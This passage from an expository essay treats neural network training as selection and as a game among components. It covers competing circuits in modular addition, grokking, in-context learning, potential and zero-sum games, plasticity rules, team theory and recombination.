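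Hennes and colleagues show the problem in a game of matching pennies, in which the learner wins a round by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Hennes and colleagues measured regret, the learner's shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight. When the learner also had a third option that always lost the round, the regret of softmax gradient descent grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while that of Hedge stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched, tails had such a small share that its score could rise only slowly. The researchers remove the extra factor by skipping the step through softmax.

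If fitnesses stay fixed, the best component eventually wins. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a mixture of fixed policies (rules for responding to inputs) with softmax weights. They also prove that if several policies tie for the highest reward, those that start with larger weights pull further ahead of the other tied policies, whereas the replicator equation would keep the ratios between their weights constant.

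The researchers then tested the idea on a language model with one billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. They first trained the model on transcripts of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After this training, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, using only questions labelled A. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, not on the character's name. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. When the reinforcement learning used label B instead, it selected Bob.

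The original model had scored about 65% on these questions, so the reinforcement learning mostly changed which character the model expressed and added little ability. This is fairly literally selection, but Barzdukas and colleagues had installed both characters themselves.

### Weights that are not shares

Under gradient descent, a single weight w changes at the rate g = −∂L/∂w. This rate is not scaled by the weight's current size, as it would be in reproduction. Most weights in a network are also not shares of a total.

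Circuits behave differently, because they contain weights in series. Suppose a signal passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so that the strength of the path is w = ab. Each weight's gradient depends on the other: da/dt = bg and db/dt = ag. If the two are equal and positive, the path's strength changes at the rate

dw/dt = 2wg,

so it grows in proportion to itself, as a replicator's share does. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks every weight. With decay at rate λ the equation becomes dw/dt = 2w(g − λ), and a path shrinks if its contribution to lowering the loss is too small to offset the decay.

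This looks like the replicator equation with λ in place of the average fitness. But the paths here don't have to share a fixed total. They compete because they reduce the same errors. Once one path has removed an error, g drops for every other path that would have removed it.

### How training differs from natural selection

The "population" in all of these equations is the set of components inside one network. Natural selection acts on many organisms that live and die, whereas training runs one complete network and calculates how the loss would change if each weight shifted slightly while the others stayed fixed. A component therefore competes partly with slightly different versions of itself that never exist.

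Biological mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, and selection then retains the useful ones. In training, the gradient gives the direction of improvement before the weights change. The contrast is weaker for whole populations, because random variation among many individuals can add up to directed change in their average. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Russell Lande's equation for the evolution of an average trait is literally gradient ascent, since it multiplies the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness by the available genetic variation. The paper also describes a class of evolutionary algorithms based on a model from population genetics, which in a limit become equivalent to a standard form of gradient descent.

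Unlike the replicator equation, training changes what a component does while changing how much it counts. A neuron that responds to vertical edges early in training may respond to corners later, and it isn't obvious whether to call this one variant succeeding or another replacing it.

Nothing in a network reproduces. A circuit gains influence when its weights grow, without copying itself, and the weights carry over from one training step to the next. Kin selection relies on offspring that inherit a parent's strategy, so it has no direct counterpart here. Extinction is also less final than under the replicator equation, because a single weight at zero starts growing again as soon as its gradient is nonzero.

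### Weights as a record of the past

One could object that training gives components a memory, because every weight is the result of everything that happened during training. In the softmax version of the replicator equation, the score is a running total of past payoffs.

Gene frequencies are a record in the same sense. The frequency of tit-for-tat in a population reflects its past success, but a tit-for-tat player needs its own memory to retaliate.

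In the prisoner's dilemma, the running total is not enough by itself to produce cooperation. Suppose a learner keeps one score for cooperating and one for defecting, and after each round adds to each score what that move would have earned against the partner's actual move. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 more if the partner defects, so after n rounds in which the partner cooperates and m in which it defects, the score for defecting is ahead by 2n + m. The learner therefore drifts towards defection whatever the partner does, and fastest when the partner always cooperates, so although the scores depend on the partner's moves, they give the partner no reason to cooperate.

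A transformer's components can have memory within a single text, but this is separate from selection by training, because they would still have it if the weights never changed again.

### Which circuits survive in modular addition

The clearest experiments on competing circuits use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, for example, 40 + 30 = 11. A network can solve this by placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles. The step from one number to the next can have different sizes, called frequencies, and 59 numbers allow 29 distinct circles. Because the network's weights start out random, all 29 are faintly present before training.

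Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks on this task with strong weight decay and measured the strength of each circle throughout training. Only three to five circles survived, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. Across ten sets of starting vectors, with fifty runs each, a circle's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. When the researchers changed the initial strengths, a circle survived almost every time if it began much stronger than the others, but rarely if it began much weaker.

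A circle's strength and growth rate in the first few steps predicted with 83.8% accuracy whether it would survive. That is weak evidence unless the sample contained equal numbers of survivors and losers, because if four of 29 circles survive, a rule that predicts failure for every circle is right 86% of the time. The experiment with altered strengths is better evidence that a head start matters.

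The circles compete for room in the network, but the network needs several of the survivors to do the task well. When Ding and colleagues removed all the circles but one, the network could not do the task. With two it still made large errors, and with three the loss fell almost to zero.

Weight decay creates the scarcity that eliminates some circles. Without it, every circle persisted and the network failed on sums it had not seen. More circles also survived when each number had a longer vector to represent it, though this effect was milder.

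The curves do not follow the replicator equation, however. Ding and colleagues first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which model interacting species. Like the replicator equation, they make growth depend on products of population sizes. They overfitted the data and became unstable when used to predict a whole run. A linear equation, which has no such products, described the curves well. In the fitted equation, some pairs of circles increased each other's growth and others reduced it.

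*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later mathematical analysis, finds multiplicative growth at a finer scale. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and each frequency grows at a rate that depends on the product of two measures of its strength in that neuron and on how well the neuron's phases line up. If all the frequencies begin equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment is certain to dominate the neuron. Linear curves for a whole network may be compatible with multiplicative growth inside each neuron, since each circle's strength is a sum over many neurons.

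*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) reports a similar sorting in small networks that compute logical formulas, where training amplifies some candidate features that start close to a useful pattern and rejects others that looked equally plausible early on. The claim covers only small networks.

### Efficient circuits in grokking

Initial strength cannot explain every case, because a circuit that is strong early may lose later. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, and begins to get the new ones right only after much more training. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that this happens because a generalising circuit, which is slower to learn but more efficient, replaces the memorising one.

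"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" defines an efficient circuit as one that produces large outputs from small weights. The outputs are the logits, the scores that a network gives to the possible answers, and the size of the weights is measured by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Efficiency in this sense is unrelated to Pareto efficiency, because a circuit can be efficient even if a different arrangement of the whole network would have a lower loss.

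Weight decay favours circuits with smaller weights, because it adds a penalty proportional to half the squared norm of the weights. Suppose two circuits give the same outputs, one with a norm of 2 and the other with a norm of 3. Their penalties are in the ratio of 2 to 4.5, so training can lower the total loss by shifting computation to the lower-norm circuit even after every training answer is right. The network also improves on test examples, which are not used in training, because the lower-norm circuit happens to be the one that generalises.

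Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already handles the new examples. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical size. Varma and colleagues derived predictions from this and tested them on small transformers doing addition modulo 113.

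They took networks that had learned the task perfectly and continued to train them on a small part of the original data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining examples collapsed from near-perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. This critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. They also trained 200 networks near the critical size, looking for a mixture of the two circuits. At least six ended with middling accuracy, in one case 83%, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising.

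The explanation relies on weight decay, but grokking also occurs, more slowly, without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favors small weights in some other way, and they acknowledge that their account is incomplete. Ungrokking is still strong evidence for selection among circuits, because the researchers predicted it before anyone had reported it and because changing the data reverses the outcome.

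### Rivals that share parts

The memorising and generalising circuits in this theory are separate and compete with each other. Circuits can also overlap, in which case one circuit's success may depend on another that will later replace it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in a two-layer transformer.

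Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them, which the network had to label. It could do this in context, by finding the matching character and copying the label beside it. It could also recall from training which label belonged to the character, then find that label in the sequence and copy it. Singh and colleagues told the strategies apart by swapping the two labels. The in-context strategy then gives the swapped label, while the recall strategy gives the original one.

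The in-context strategy appeared first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network shifted from it to recall. Almost all of the change occurred in the first layer, where the attention heads (the parts that pass information between positions) switched from reading the previous position to reading the current one. The second layer, which does the copying, served both strategies. Putting its final weights into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, except in the very earliest versions.

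The shared layer was necessary for the in-context strategy to appear quickly. On data that only this strategy could solve, a new network made little progress. When Singh and colleagues gave it the finished second layer from an earlier run and kept that layer fixed, it learned fast. They repeated this with second layers from a run in which only recall could work. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training helped, while earlier and later ones did not.

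Their mathematical model has the loss

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α|a|²|d|².

Here E₁ is the error of the in-context mechanism, which consists of the vectors a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of the recall mechanism, which consists of d, b and c. The mechanisms cooperate through b and c but compete through the last term, which penalises having both a and d. The constant μ gives recall a long-run advantage, because the loss can reach zero only if E₂ does. In the simulation, d is eight times as long as a and takes longer to learn, so the in-context mechanism rises first and then disappears.

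If μ is zero, the faster mechanism should win permanently. Singh and colleagues therefore made the in-context strategy easier by showing exactly the same drawing of the character twice, and the strategy persisted in both the small network and one with twelve layers. So a circuit's fitness depends on the data and on what the other parts currently do, just as a strategy's payoff depends on the rest of the population.

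### Selection added by design

Researchers have also built selection into training deliberately. In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan (2026) gave each of the 768 hidden neurons in a network for recognising handwritten digits a "mass" that multiplies its weights. Gradient descent updated the weights, and a separate step updated the masses using the replicator equation or one of two variants. The complete network reached 98% accuracy. Removing the 35% of neurons with the lowest masses reduced accuracy to 95.5%, and removing half reduced it to about 88%.

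No neurons died out during training, although the title suggests they did. After twenty passes through the data, every neuron's mass was still at least 0.6, from a starting value of 1. Shah and Khan removed neurons only afterwards, at thresholds they chose, and all the results come from a single random seed. Their measure of fitness also differs from the one in the exact case. It uses the size of the loss gradient and ignores its sign, so a neuron scores well if changing its mass would strongly affect the loss, even if increasing its mass would make the loss worse. The experiment shows that one can train a network with a replicator rule attached, but not that gradient descent contains such a rule.

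*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) puts the competition into the loss instead. Its networks developed modules that specialised in different groups of data, without losing accuracy compared with an ordinary network. Only a few layers had such modules, so the method has not yet produced specialised circuits that run through the whole network.

### When selection might produce agent-like modules

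The circuits described so far compute something, such as a sum or a label. An agent-like module would also rank possible outcomes and choose actions that lead to the ones it ranks highly. A network with several of these modules might resemble Wentworth's pizza committee. Alignment researchers have conjectured several conditions under which training would favour such an arrangement.

One conjecture is that an animal's brain might contain two searchers to handle decisions in which the crucial information arrives late. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight or flee before it has had time to judge the predator's strength. It could prepare both plans in parallel and pick one at the last moment. If each plan requires a search through possible actions, two searchers could work on them at the same time. With more time, a single searcher could handle both in turn.

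Another argument rests on how easily training finds small circuits. A small circuit constrains fewer weights, so more settings of the whole network contain it. Training might therefore find four small circuits that each serve one goal more easily than one large circuit that serves all four. Changing goals could also favor separate subsystems. If the need for food is constant and predators appear only now and then, separate subsystems would let training adjust one without damaging the other.

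A network might also develop agent-like parts by learning to predict agents. The most compact way to predict how a group of people will settle a dispute may be to represent what each person wants and work out how they would respond to one another. If the network's own actions then depended on that model, it could act like a committee. Training on some tasks may also favor networks in which one part proposes answers and another looks for faults in them.

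The existing experiments relate to these ideas only indirectly. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can select among whole policies, but they did not show that training creates those policies. The modules in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* divide up data, and none of them has goals. The two strategies that Singh and colleagues studied used the same second layer, which is some evidence against the assumption that different strategies need separate parts of the network, at least when the network is that small.

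Both conjectures could be tested more directly. To test the one about late information, one could train a network on a game in which the deciding variable enters only at the last layer. If the conjecture is right, the earlier layers should develop a separate module for each case, and the last layer should switch between them. To test the one about small circuits, one could vary how easily a task divides into parts, for example by training a network to find the median of two equally large groups of random numbers combined. If the groups are far apart, the network needs only the largest number in the lower group and the smallest in the upper one, which two independent modules can find. As the groups move closer together, more comparisons between them matter, and the advantage of separate modules should disappear.

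## Whether the parts of a network share an interest

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma received the same payoff in every cell of the table, neither could gain at the other's expense, so there would be no exploitation for memory, patience and assortment to prevent. Whether the components of a network have conflicting interests depends on the payoff training gives each one.

In ordinary training, the natural candidate for a shared interest is the negative of the loss, which is the same for every component. Other learning rules, including some that neuroscientists have measured in brains, adjust each connection using only the signals that reach it, and these rules can make components work against one another.

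### Common-interest, potential and zero-sum games

In a common-interest game, the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, recall that the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner pointed out that the outcome with the highest payoff in such a game must be a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing strategy, every player would gain, so the outcome could not have had the highest payoff.

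In a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, the payoffs always add up to zero. No player can gain unless another loses, so every outcome is Pareto efficient.

In a potential game, players' payoffs can differ, but when one player changes strategy and the others don't, a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. In a common-interest game, the shared payoff is a potential. *Neural networks and games* (Neary, 2026) cites a 1996 result by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley that in a potential game with finitely many strategies, players who keep making profitable changes one at a time must end at a Nash equilibrium. Each change raises the potential, which can't rise forever because it has finitely many possible values.

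A high potential need not be good for the players, however. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is a potential game, with this potential:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | 2 | 3 |

A player who switches to defection gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The potential rises by the same amounts, so it is highest when both players defect. If both received the potential as their payoff, they would have the same incentives as before, but joint defection would be the best outcome for both.

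The dilemma comes from the rest of the payoffs, in which a partner's cooperation adds 3 to a player's payoff and a partner's defection subtracts 2, whatever the player does. This part can't influence the player's choice, but it makes joint defection inefficient. To tell whether players are in a dilemma, one therefore has to know how each player's move affects the others' payoffs, not just how the players adjust to one another.

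Neary proves that Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982 as a model of memory, are mathematically equivalent to a class of potential games in which each player has two actions. Each neuron in these networks has a state of +1 or −1. To update its state, it adds a fixed bias to the sum of its neighbours' states, weighted by connection strength, and takes the sign of the total. In the equivalent game, the neurons are the players, their states are the moves, and the stable patterns are the Nash equilibria. The equivalence requires each connection to be equally strong in both directions, and it applies to a network in use, where the neurons change state while the weights stay fixed.

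One of Neary's examples has four neurons in a row. The two on the left switch to +1 only if all their neighbours are at +1, while the two on the right need only one such neighbour. The designer wanted two stable patterns, all +1 and all −1. But the pattern −1, −1, +1, +1 is stable too, and it has the highest potential of the three. If the network starts with only the last neuron at +1, it reaches the intended pattern of all −1 when that neuron updates first, but ends in the unintended pattern when the third neuron updates first.

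### A player at every neuron

*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) describes in detail the kind of training game introduced earlier, in which the players are imaginary agents. Every neuron except the inputs has a player, called a protagonist, that chooses the weights on the connections into that neuron. All protagonists receive the same payoff.

The protagonists' payoff depends on some auxiliary players. For each training example, an antagonist chooses a straight line that never rises above the loss curve, and receives the line's height at the network's output. Suppose the loss is (z − 1)², where z is the output and 1 is the correct answer. If the output is 3, the loss is 4, and the antagonist's best choice is the tangent at that point, 4z − 8, which also has a height of 4 there. Any line with a greater height there would be above the curve. Each protagonist receives the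 antagonist's payoff with its sign reversed, which is minus the loss when the antagonist plays its best line.

Every neuron also has a zanni, named after the comic servants of Italian theatre, which does the same for the activation function. For each training example, it chooses a line below the function and receives the value the line produces. When the antagonist and all the zannis play their best lines, the slope of the protagonists' payoff is exactly the negative gradient of the loss. Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, amounts to working out those best lines.

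All players move at once, so the lines stay fixed when one protagonist considers different weights, and its payoff is a straight-line function of its own weights. If the weights can take any value, the protagonist can gain by moving uphill unless the slope is zero. Schuurmans and Zinkevich therefore prove that, in this case, each Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to exactly one critical point of the loss, a point where the gradient is zero. When the weights must stay within limits, the equilibria correspond to Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points, where the gradient may be nonzero at the edge of the permitted range, provided that any improvement would require crossing the edge.

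So the equilibria include poor local minima and saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The auxiliary players make every critical point an equilibrium. If a protagonist faced the true loss, it could sometimes leave a local minimum by jumping to distant weights with a lower loss. The fixed lines don't show that lower loss because they describe only the slope at the present weights, which is also all that gradient descent uses.

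The theorem applies to networks without loops whose activation functions are differentiable and convex, meaning that their graphs are smooth and never bend downwards. It does not cover the popular rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, because its graph has a corner at zero. But a smooth function can approximate it as closely as one likes. Schuurmans and Zinkevich also extend the theory to non-convex activation functions in an appendix.

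For a network with one layer and a convex loss, every equilibrium is a global minimum. For deeper networks, Schuurmans and Zinkevich do not expect the protagonists to reach the best joint strategy.

They also trained networks by giving each neuron its own learning algorithm. The most successful algorithm, regret matching, favours each option in proportion to how much better it would have done than the learner's past choices. On handwritten digits, networks trained this way made fewer test errors than those trained with standard methods. In a fully connected network, regret matching also set 32%, 26% and 63% of the weights in the three layers to zero. The exponentiated rule was not competitive even after tuning. So neurons that learn separately from a common payoff can form a good network, but the result depends on the learning rule.

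### A shared payoff with a bad equilibrium

Two weights are enough to show how components with the same payoff can get stuck. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through a weight a and then a weight b, and the output ab should be 1. The loss is

L = (ab − 1)².

Let each weight be a player with payoff −L. At (0, 0), the output is zero and the loss is 1. If only one of a and b changes, the output stays at zero, so neither player can gain by moving alone. This makes (0, 0) a Nash equilibrium, although a joint move to (1, 1) would reduce the loss to zero and benefit both.

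This depends on treating the weights as separate players. If one player could set both a and b freely, (0, 0) would no longer be an equilibrium. *Grammars for Games*, an essay that presents backpropagation as a game, leaves open whether the players are single neurons, layers or whole networks.

Whether training reaches the bad equilibrium depends on where it starts. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives

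da/dt = 2b(1 − ab) and db/dt = 2a(1 − ab).

The weights start at (0.1, 0.1) and stay equal as they grow to (1, 1), where the loss is zero. The output u = ab follows du/dt = 4u(1 − u), which is the replicator equation for a strategy with a constant payoff advantage of 4.

From exactly (0.1, −0.1) the weights stay opposite. Substituting b = −a gives

da/dt = −2a(1 + a²),

so both weights shrink to zero. The loss falls from 1.0201 to 1 and then stops falling. At each moment the flow improves the shared payoff as steeply as it can, and it ends at the inferior equilibrium.

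This happens only if a and b are exactly opposite. Their sum changes at the rate 2(a + b)(1 − ab), so a sum of zero stays zero, but any other sum grows while the weights are small. From (0.1, −0.09), training stays near the origin for a while and then moves away to a solution. Making the initial sum ten times smaller adds only about 1.15 units of time to the delay. This fits Schuurmans and Zinkevich's remark that a critical point reached in training is almost certain to be a local minimum and not a saddle. Small disturbances do not move a network out of a poor local minimum as easily as they move it off a saddle.

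A shared payoff also doesn't determine which player should do what. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team's payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to toss a coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. This is a Nash equilibrium because, if one taxi tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does.

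Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, in a common-interest game, any local optimum among strategies that treat interchangeable players alike is a Nash equilibrium. The taxis could still do better if they changed together and took different roles. Similarly, two neurons with the same connections and identical starting weights never specialise, because gradient descent gives them identical corrections. Random initial weights normally prevent this.

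### Learning rules that use only local signals

Reversing the learning rule of one weight turns the two-weight example into a conflict. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, study such reversals because connections in the brain can respond to the same local signals with opposite changes. If b follows the reversed rule, the equations become

da/dt = 2b(1 − ab) and db/dt = −2a(1 − ab).

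Now a moves to lower the loss and b moves to raise it, so the payoffs are −L and L, a zero-sum game. The quantity a² + b² stays constant because the two weights' contributions to its change cancel. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), the weights therefore circle the origin forever, while the loss oscillates between about 0.98 and 1.02. They can't reach a solution, because every point with ab = 1 is at least √2 from the origin.

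Larger networks can tolerate some conflict. Ninou and colleagues analysed linear networks, in which neurons only add up weighted inputs, and found that reversing some of the learning rules can leave the solutions stable. Networks with many more hidden neurons than inputs were the most robust. The solutions became unstable if more than half of the connections in the output layer followed the reversed rule. The reversal sometimes sped up learning, because temporarily raising the loss moved the weights away from a saddle.

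Ordinary gradient descent cannot produce this kind of conflict. If a slight increase in a changes the correction to b, an equal increase in b changes the correction to a by the same amount, because both effects come from the same second derivative of the loss. These effects form a matrix, with a row for each weight's correction and a column for each weight that changes. Under gradient descent, this matrix is always symmetric.

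Other learning rules can give a matrix that is not symmetric. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. In the antisymmetric part, entries mirrored across the diagonal are equal in size and opposite in sign. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 2) has a symmetric part with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and an antisymmetric part with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) calls a game a potential game if its matrix is symmetric everywhere and a Hamiltonian game if it is antisymmetric everywhere.

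In *Neural Learning as a Game Induced by Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Fan and Mysore (2026) apply this split to a rule from neuroscience. Biological neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection strengthens or weakens according to the delay between a spike in the sending neuron and one in the receiving neuron. The rule uses no loss and no error signal from elsewhere in the network.

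Fan and Mysore model a circuit in which several input neurons connect to a single output neuron. They average over the randomness of the spikes and keep only the first-order effect of the inputs on the output neuron's firing rate. The weights then change at a rate proportional to Aw, where w is the list of weights and A is a fixed matrix. The entries of A depend on the plasticity rule, the electrical response to each input spike, and how the input spikes are correlated in time.

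Writing A = S + K, where S is the symmetric part and K the antisymmetric part, gives two games with the input neurons as players and their weights as strategies. In the potential game, every player receives

V = ½ wᵀSw = ½ Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ.

In the zero-sum game, player i receives wᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼwⱼ. These payoffs sum to zero because each product wᵢwⱼ appears once with Kᵢⱼ and once with Kⱼᵢ = −Kᵢⱼ. If every player moves up the slope of its own combined payoff, the weights follow the plasticity rule.

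The shapes of two curves determine how much of each game is present. One curve gives the change in a connection for each delay between spikes, and the other gives the electrical response over time. Any curve is the sum of an even part, which is the same on both sides of zero, and an odd part, which changes sign. Combining the two curves' even parts, or their odd parts, produces the potential game, while combining the even part of one with the odd part of the other produces the zero-sum game.

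Without a constraint, the potential game does not settle on useful weights. If some combination of weights has a positive potential, the weights grow without limit, and if none has, they shrink towards zero or stop changing. Fan and Mysore therefore require the length of the weight vector to stay constant, which biological processes that regulate total connection strength might ensure. The circuit then finds the combination of inputs that varies most in one filtered version of the signals compared with another, as in contrastive principal component analysis, a known statistical method. But the constraint also makes the weights compete, since one can grow only if others shrink, even though all the players share the payoff V.

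The researchers simulated a circuit with two inputs, one of which repeated the other's spikes after a short delay. When both curves were even, the weights and the potential followed the predicted paths. When they replaced the plasticity curve with an odd one, the average weights followed a closed cycle, and one player's payoff rose as the other's fell. For curves halfway between these cases, competition makes up about 40% of the interaction according to the formula, measured by the squares of the matrix entries. Across many mixtures, the simulations matched the formula with a concordance of 0.991, where 1 is perfect agreement.

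Real brain circuits probably wouldn't complete such a cycle, because it requires the weights to change sign, and a biological neuron that excites its neighbours does not normally switch to inhibiting them. The weights would reach a limit at zero, where one player is eliminated. Fan and Mysore also suggest that the zero-sum part could help explain representational drift, in which individual neurons gradually change what they respond to while the population continues to carry the same information. They have not tested this on recordings from brains.

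The division into two games depends on the linear approximation and on having only one output neuron. In a nonlinear game, the matrix changes from point to point. It can be split at each point, but the antisymmetric parts may not fit together into the matrix of any single game. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) and *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) both note that a game with continuous strategies generally cannot be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. Games with finitely many strategies do have a general decomposition of this kind.

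The payoffs in the plasticity game also come from the learning rule. Fan and Mysore chose them to reproduce how the weights change, and those changes would stay the same if a term that depends only on the other players' weights were added to any player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a term of this kind makes joint defection inefficient. The analysis can therefore show whether the weights settle or cycle, but not that the outcome is efficient for the input neurons.

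### One payoff and separate information

Even when components share a payoff, each can act only on its own inputs. Economists study this situation in team theory. In the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Radner (2018) describes a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information.

Private information causes less trouble in a team than in a market. In the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a buyer and a seller miss some good trades because each can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, explains that a team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest. If each division of a company keeps its own profit, however, a manager may gain by sending false information to the head office. Paying every manager a share of the total profit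 removes that incentive.

Under profit sharing, everyone's pay falls when the total profit falls, even for managers who chose well, so pay does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. A single number such as a network's loss has the same weakness, because it does not show how much each component contributed to the result. Working that out is called credit assignment. Backpropagation partly does this by calculating, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight alone shifted slightly.

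In favourable cases, members who adjust one at a time find the best joint plan. Suppose two members each choose a number, aiming for a sum equal to an unknown quantity θ, and the team's loss is the squared error. θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each member sees θ plus independent noise with the same distribution. A member working alone would do best to choose half of the observed value, which gives an average loss of 1/2. If both do this, the average loss is still 1/2, because together they overreact to what they see.

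If one member multiplies their observation by k, the other does best to multiply by (1 − k)/2. If one starts at 1/2 and they take turns adjusting, the successive multipliers are 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, approaching 1/3. When both use 1/3, the average loss is 1/3, which is as low as they could achieve by pooling their observations. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner proved more generally in 1962 that some optimal plan uses only linear rules like these when the random quantities are normally distributed and the loss is quadratic. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans later proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time.

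Radner's result concerns static teams, in which no member's action changes what another member observes. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) shows that without this condition, linear rules may not be optimal, even for a team of two with normally distributed random quantities and a quadratic penalty. The first controller observes a random number x and can shift it, which incurs a penalty of k² times the square of the shift. The second observes the shifted value plus noise with variance 1 and has to estimate the shifted value, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. Their shared objective is to minimise the sum of the two penalties.

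Suppose k is 0.1 and x has a standard deviation of 10. The two best linear plans each have an average cost of 0.99. In one, the first controller leaves x almost unchanged, so the second incurs nearly the full cost of the noise. In the other, the first controller shrinks x almost to zero, which has a high cost but leaves the second little to estimate.

A nonlinear plan has less than half the cost. The first controller moves every positive x to 10 and every negative x to −10. The second can then identify almost perfectly which of the two values lies behind its noisy observation, so the first controller's action serves partly as a message. The average cost is about 0.404, nearly all of it from moving x.

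Neither controller can reach this plan from the best linear plan by changing alone. Witsenhausen proved that the best linear plan is also the best among all plans in which at least one controller uses a linear rule. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a common-interest game, like (0, 0) in the two-weight example. He also showed that an optimal plan exists, but it remains unknown. For the general version of the problem, deriving conditions for an optimal plan is still an open problem, according to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025).

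Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues call an information structure nonclassical when one member's action affects what another observes, but the other cannot see the information behind that action. Layers in a plain feed-forward network usually have this structure, because a later layer receives an earlier layer's output and not the original input. Most networks add no noise between layers, so they avoid the difficulty in Witsenhausen's example. But an earlier layer must still produce signals that a later layer can use, and the later layer must learn to use them, so an improvement may require both to change. Witsenhausen concluded that steepest descent, the method that underlies network training, could improve a plan but would not reliably find the best one, because the function being minimized generally has many local minima.

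## Genes, neurons and bidders selected as parts of a whole

Gradient descent adjusts each component of a network to work with the other components as they are at that moment. Recombination in sexual reproduction, some older methods for training networks, and a family of artificial markets instead give a part its own score or income and let selection act on that, although what ultimately matters is how well the whole performs.

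### Genes in a common-interest game

The genes in an organism normally all gain when it leaves more offspring. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012) turned this observation into a theorem in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*. Their simplest model has two genes, A and B, each with several variants called alleles. An organism carries one allele of each gene, and the pair determines its fitness, the expected number of its offspring. Each offspring inherits each gene from one of its two parents at random, a process called recombination.

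Let wᵢⱼ be the fitness of an organism with alleles aᵢ and bⱼ, and let xᵢ and yⱼ be the shares of those alleles in the population. Under weak selection all fitnesses are close to 1, so wᵢⱼ = 1 + sΔᵢⱼ, where s is tiny and Δᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1. Chastain and colleagues also assume that the alleles of the two genes occur independently, so the pair aᵢbⱼ makes up a share xᵢyⱼ of the population. A theorem by the geneticist Thomas Nagylaki implies that a population under weak selection stays near such a product distribution.

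Each pair contributes to the next generation in proportion to its share times its fitness. Adding up the pairs that contain aᵢ and dividing by the mean fitness w̄ gives

new xᵢ = xᵢ (Σⱼ yⱼwᵢⱼ) / w̄ = xᵢ (1 + s Σⱼ yⱼΔᵢⱼ) / (1 + sΔ̄),

where Δ̄ is the average of Δᵢⱼ over the population. The right-hand side is a known learning rule, the multiplicative weights update. A player who follows it multiplies the probability of each move by one plus a small multiple of the move's expected payoff, and then rescales. Here the players are the two genes, their moves are the alleles, and both receive the payoff Δᵢⱼ, so they are playing a common-interest game. When s is small, the rule hardly differs from exponentiated gradient descent. The version that multiplies by fitness itself is exactly the replicator equation for separate generations, as *Making the most of potential* (2021) points out.

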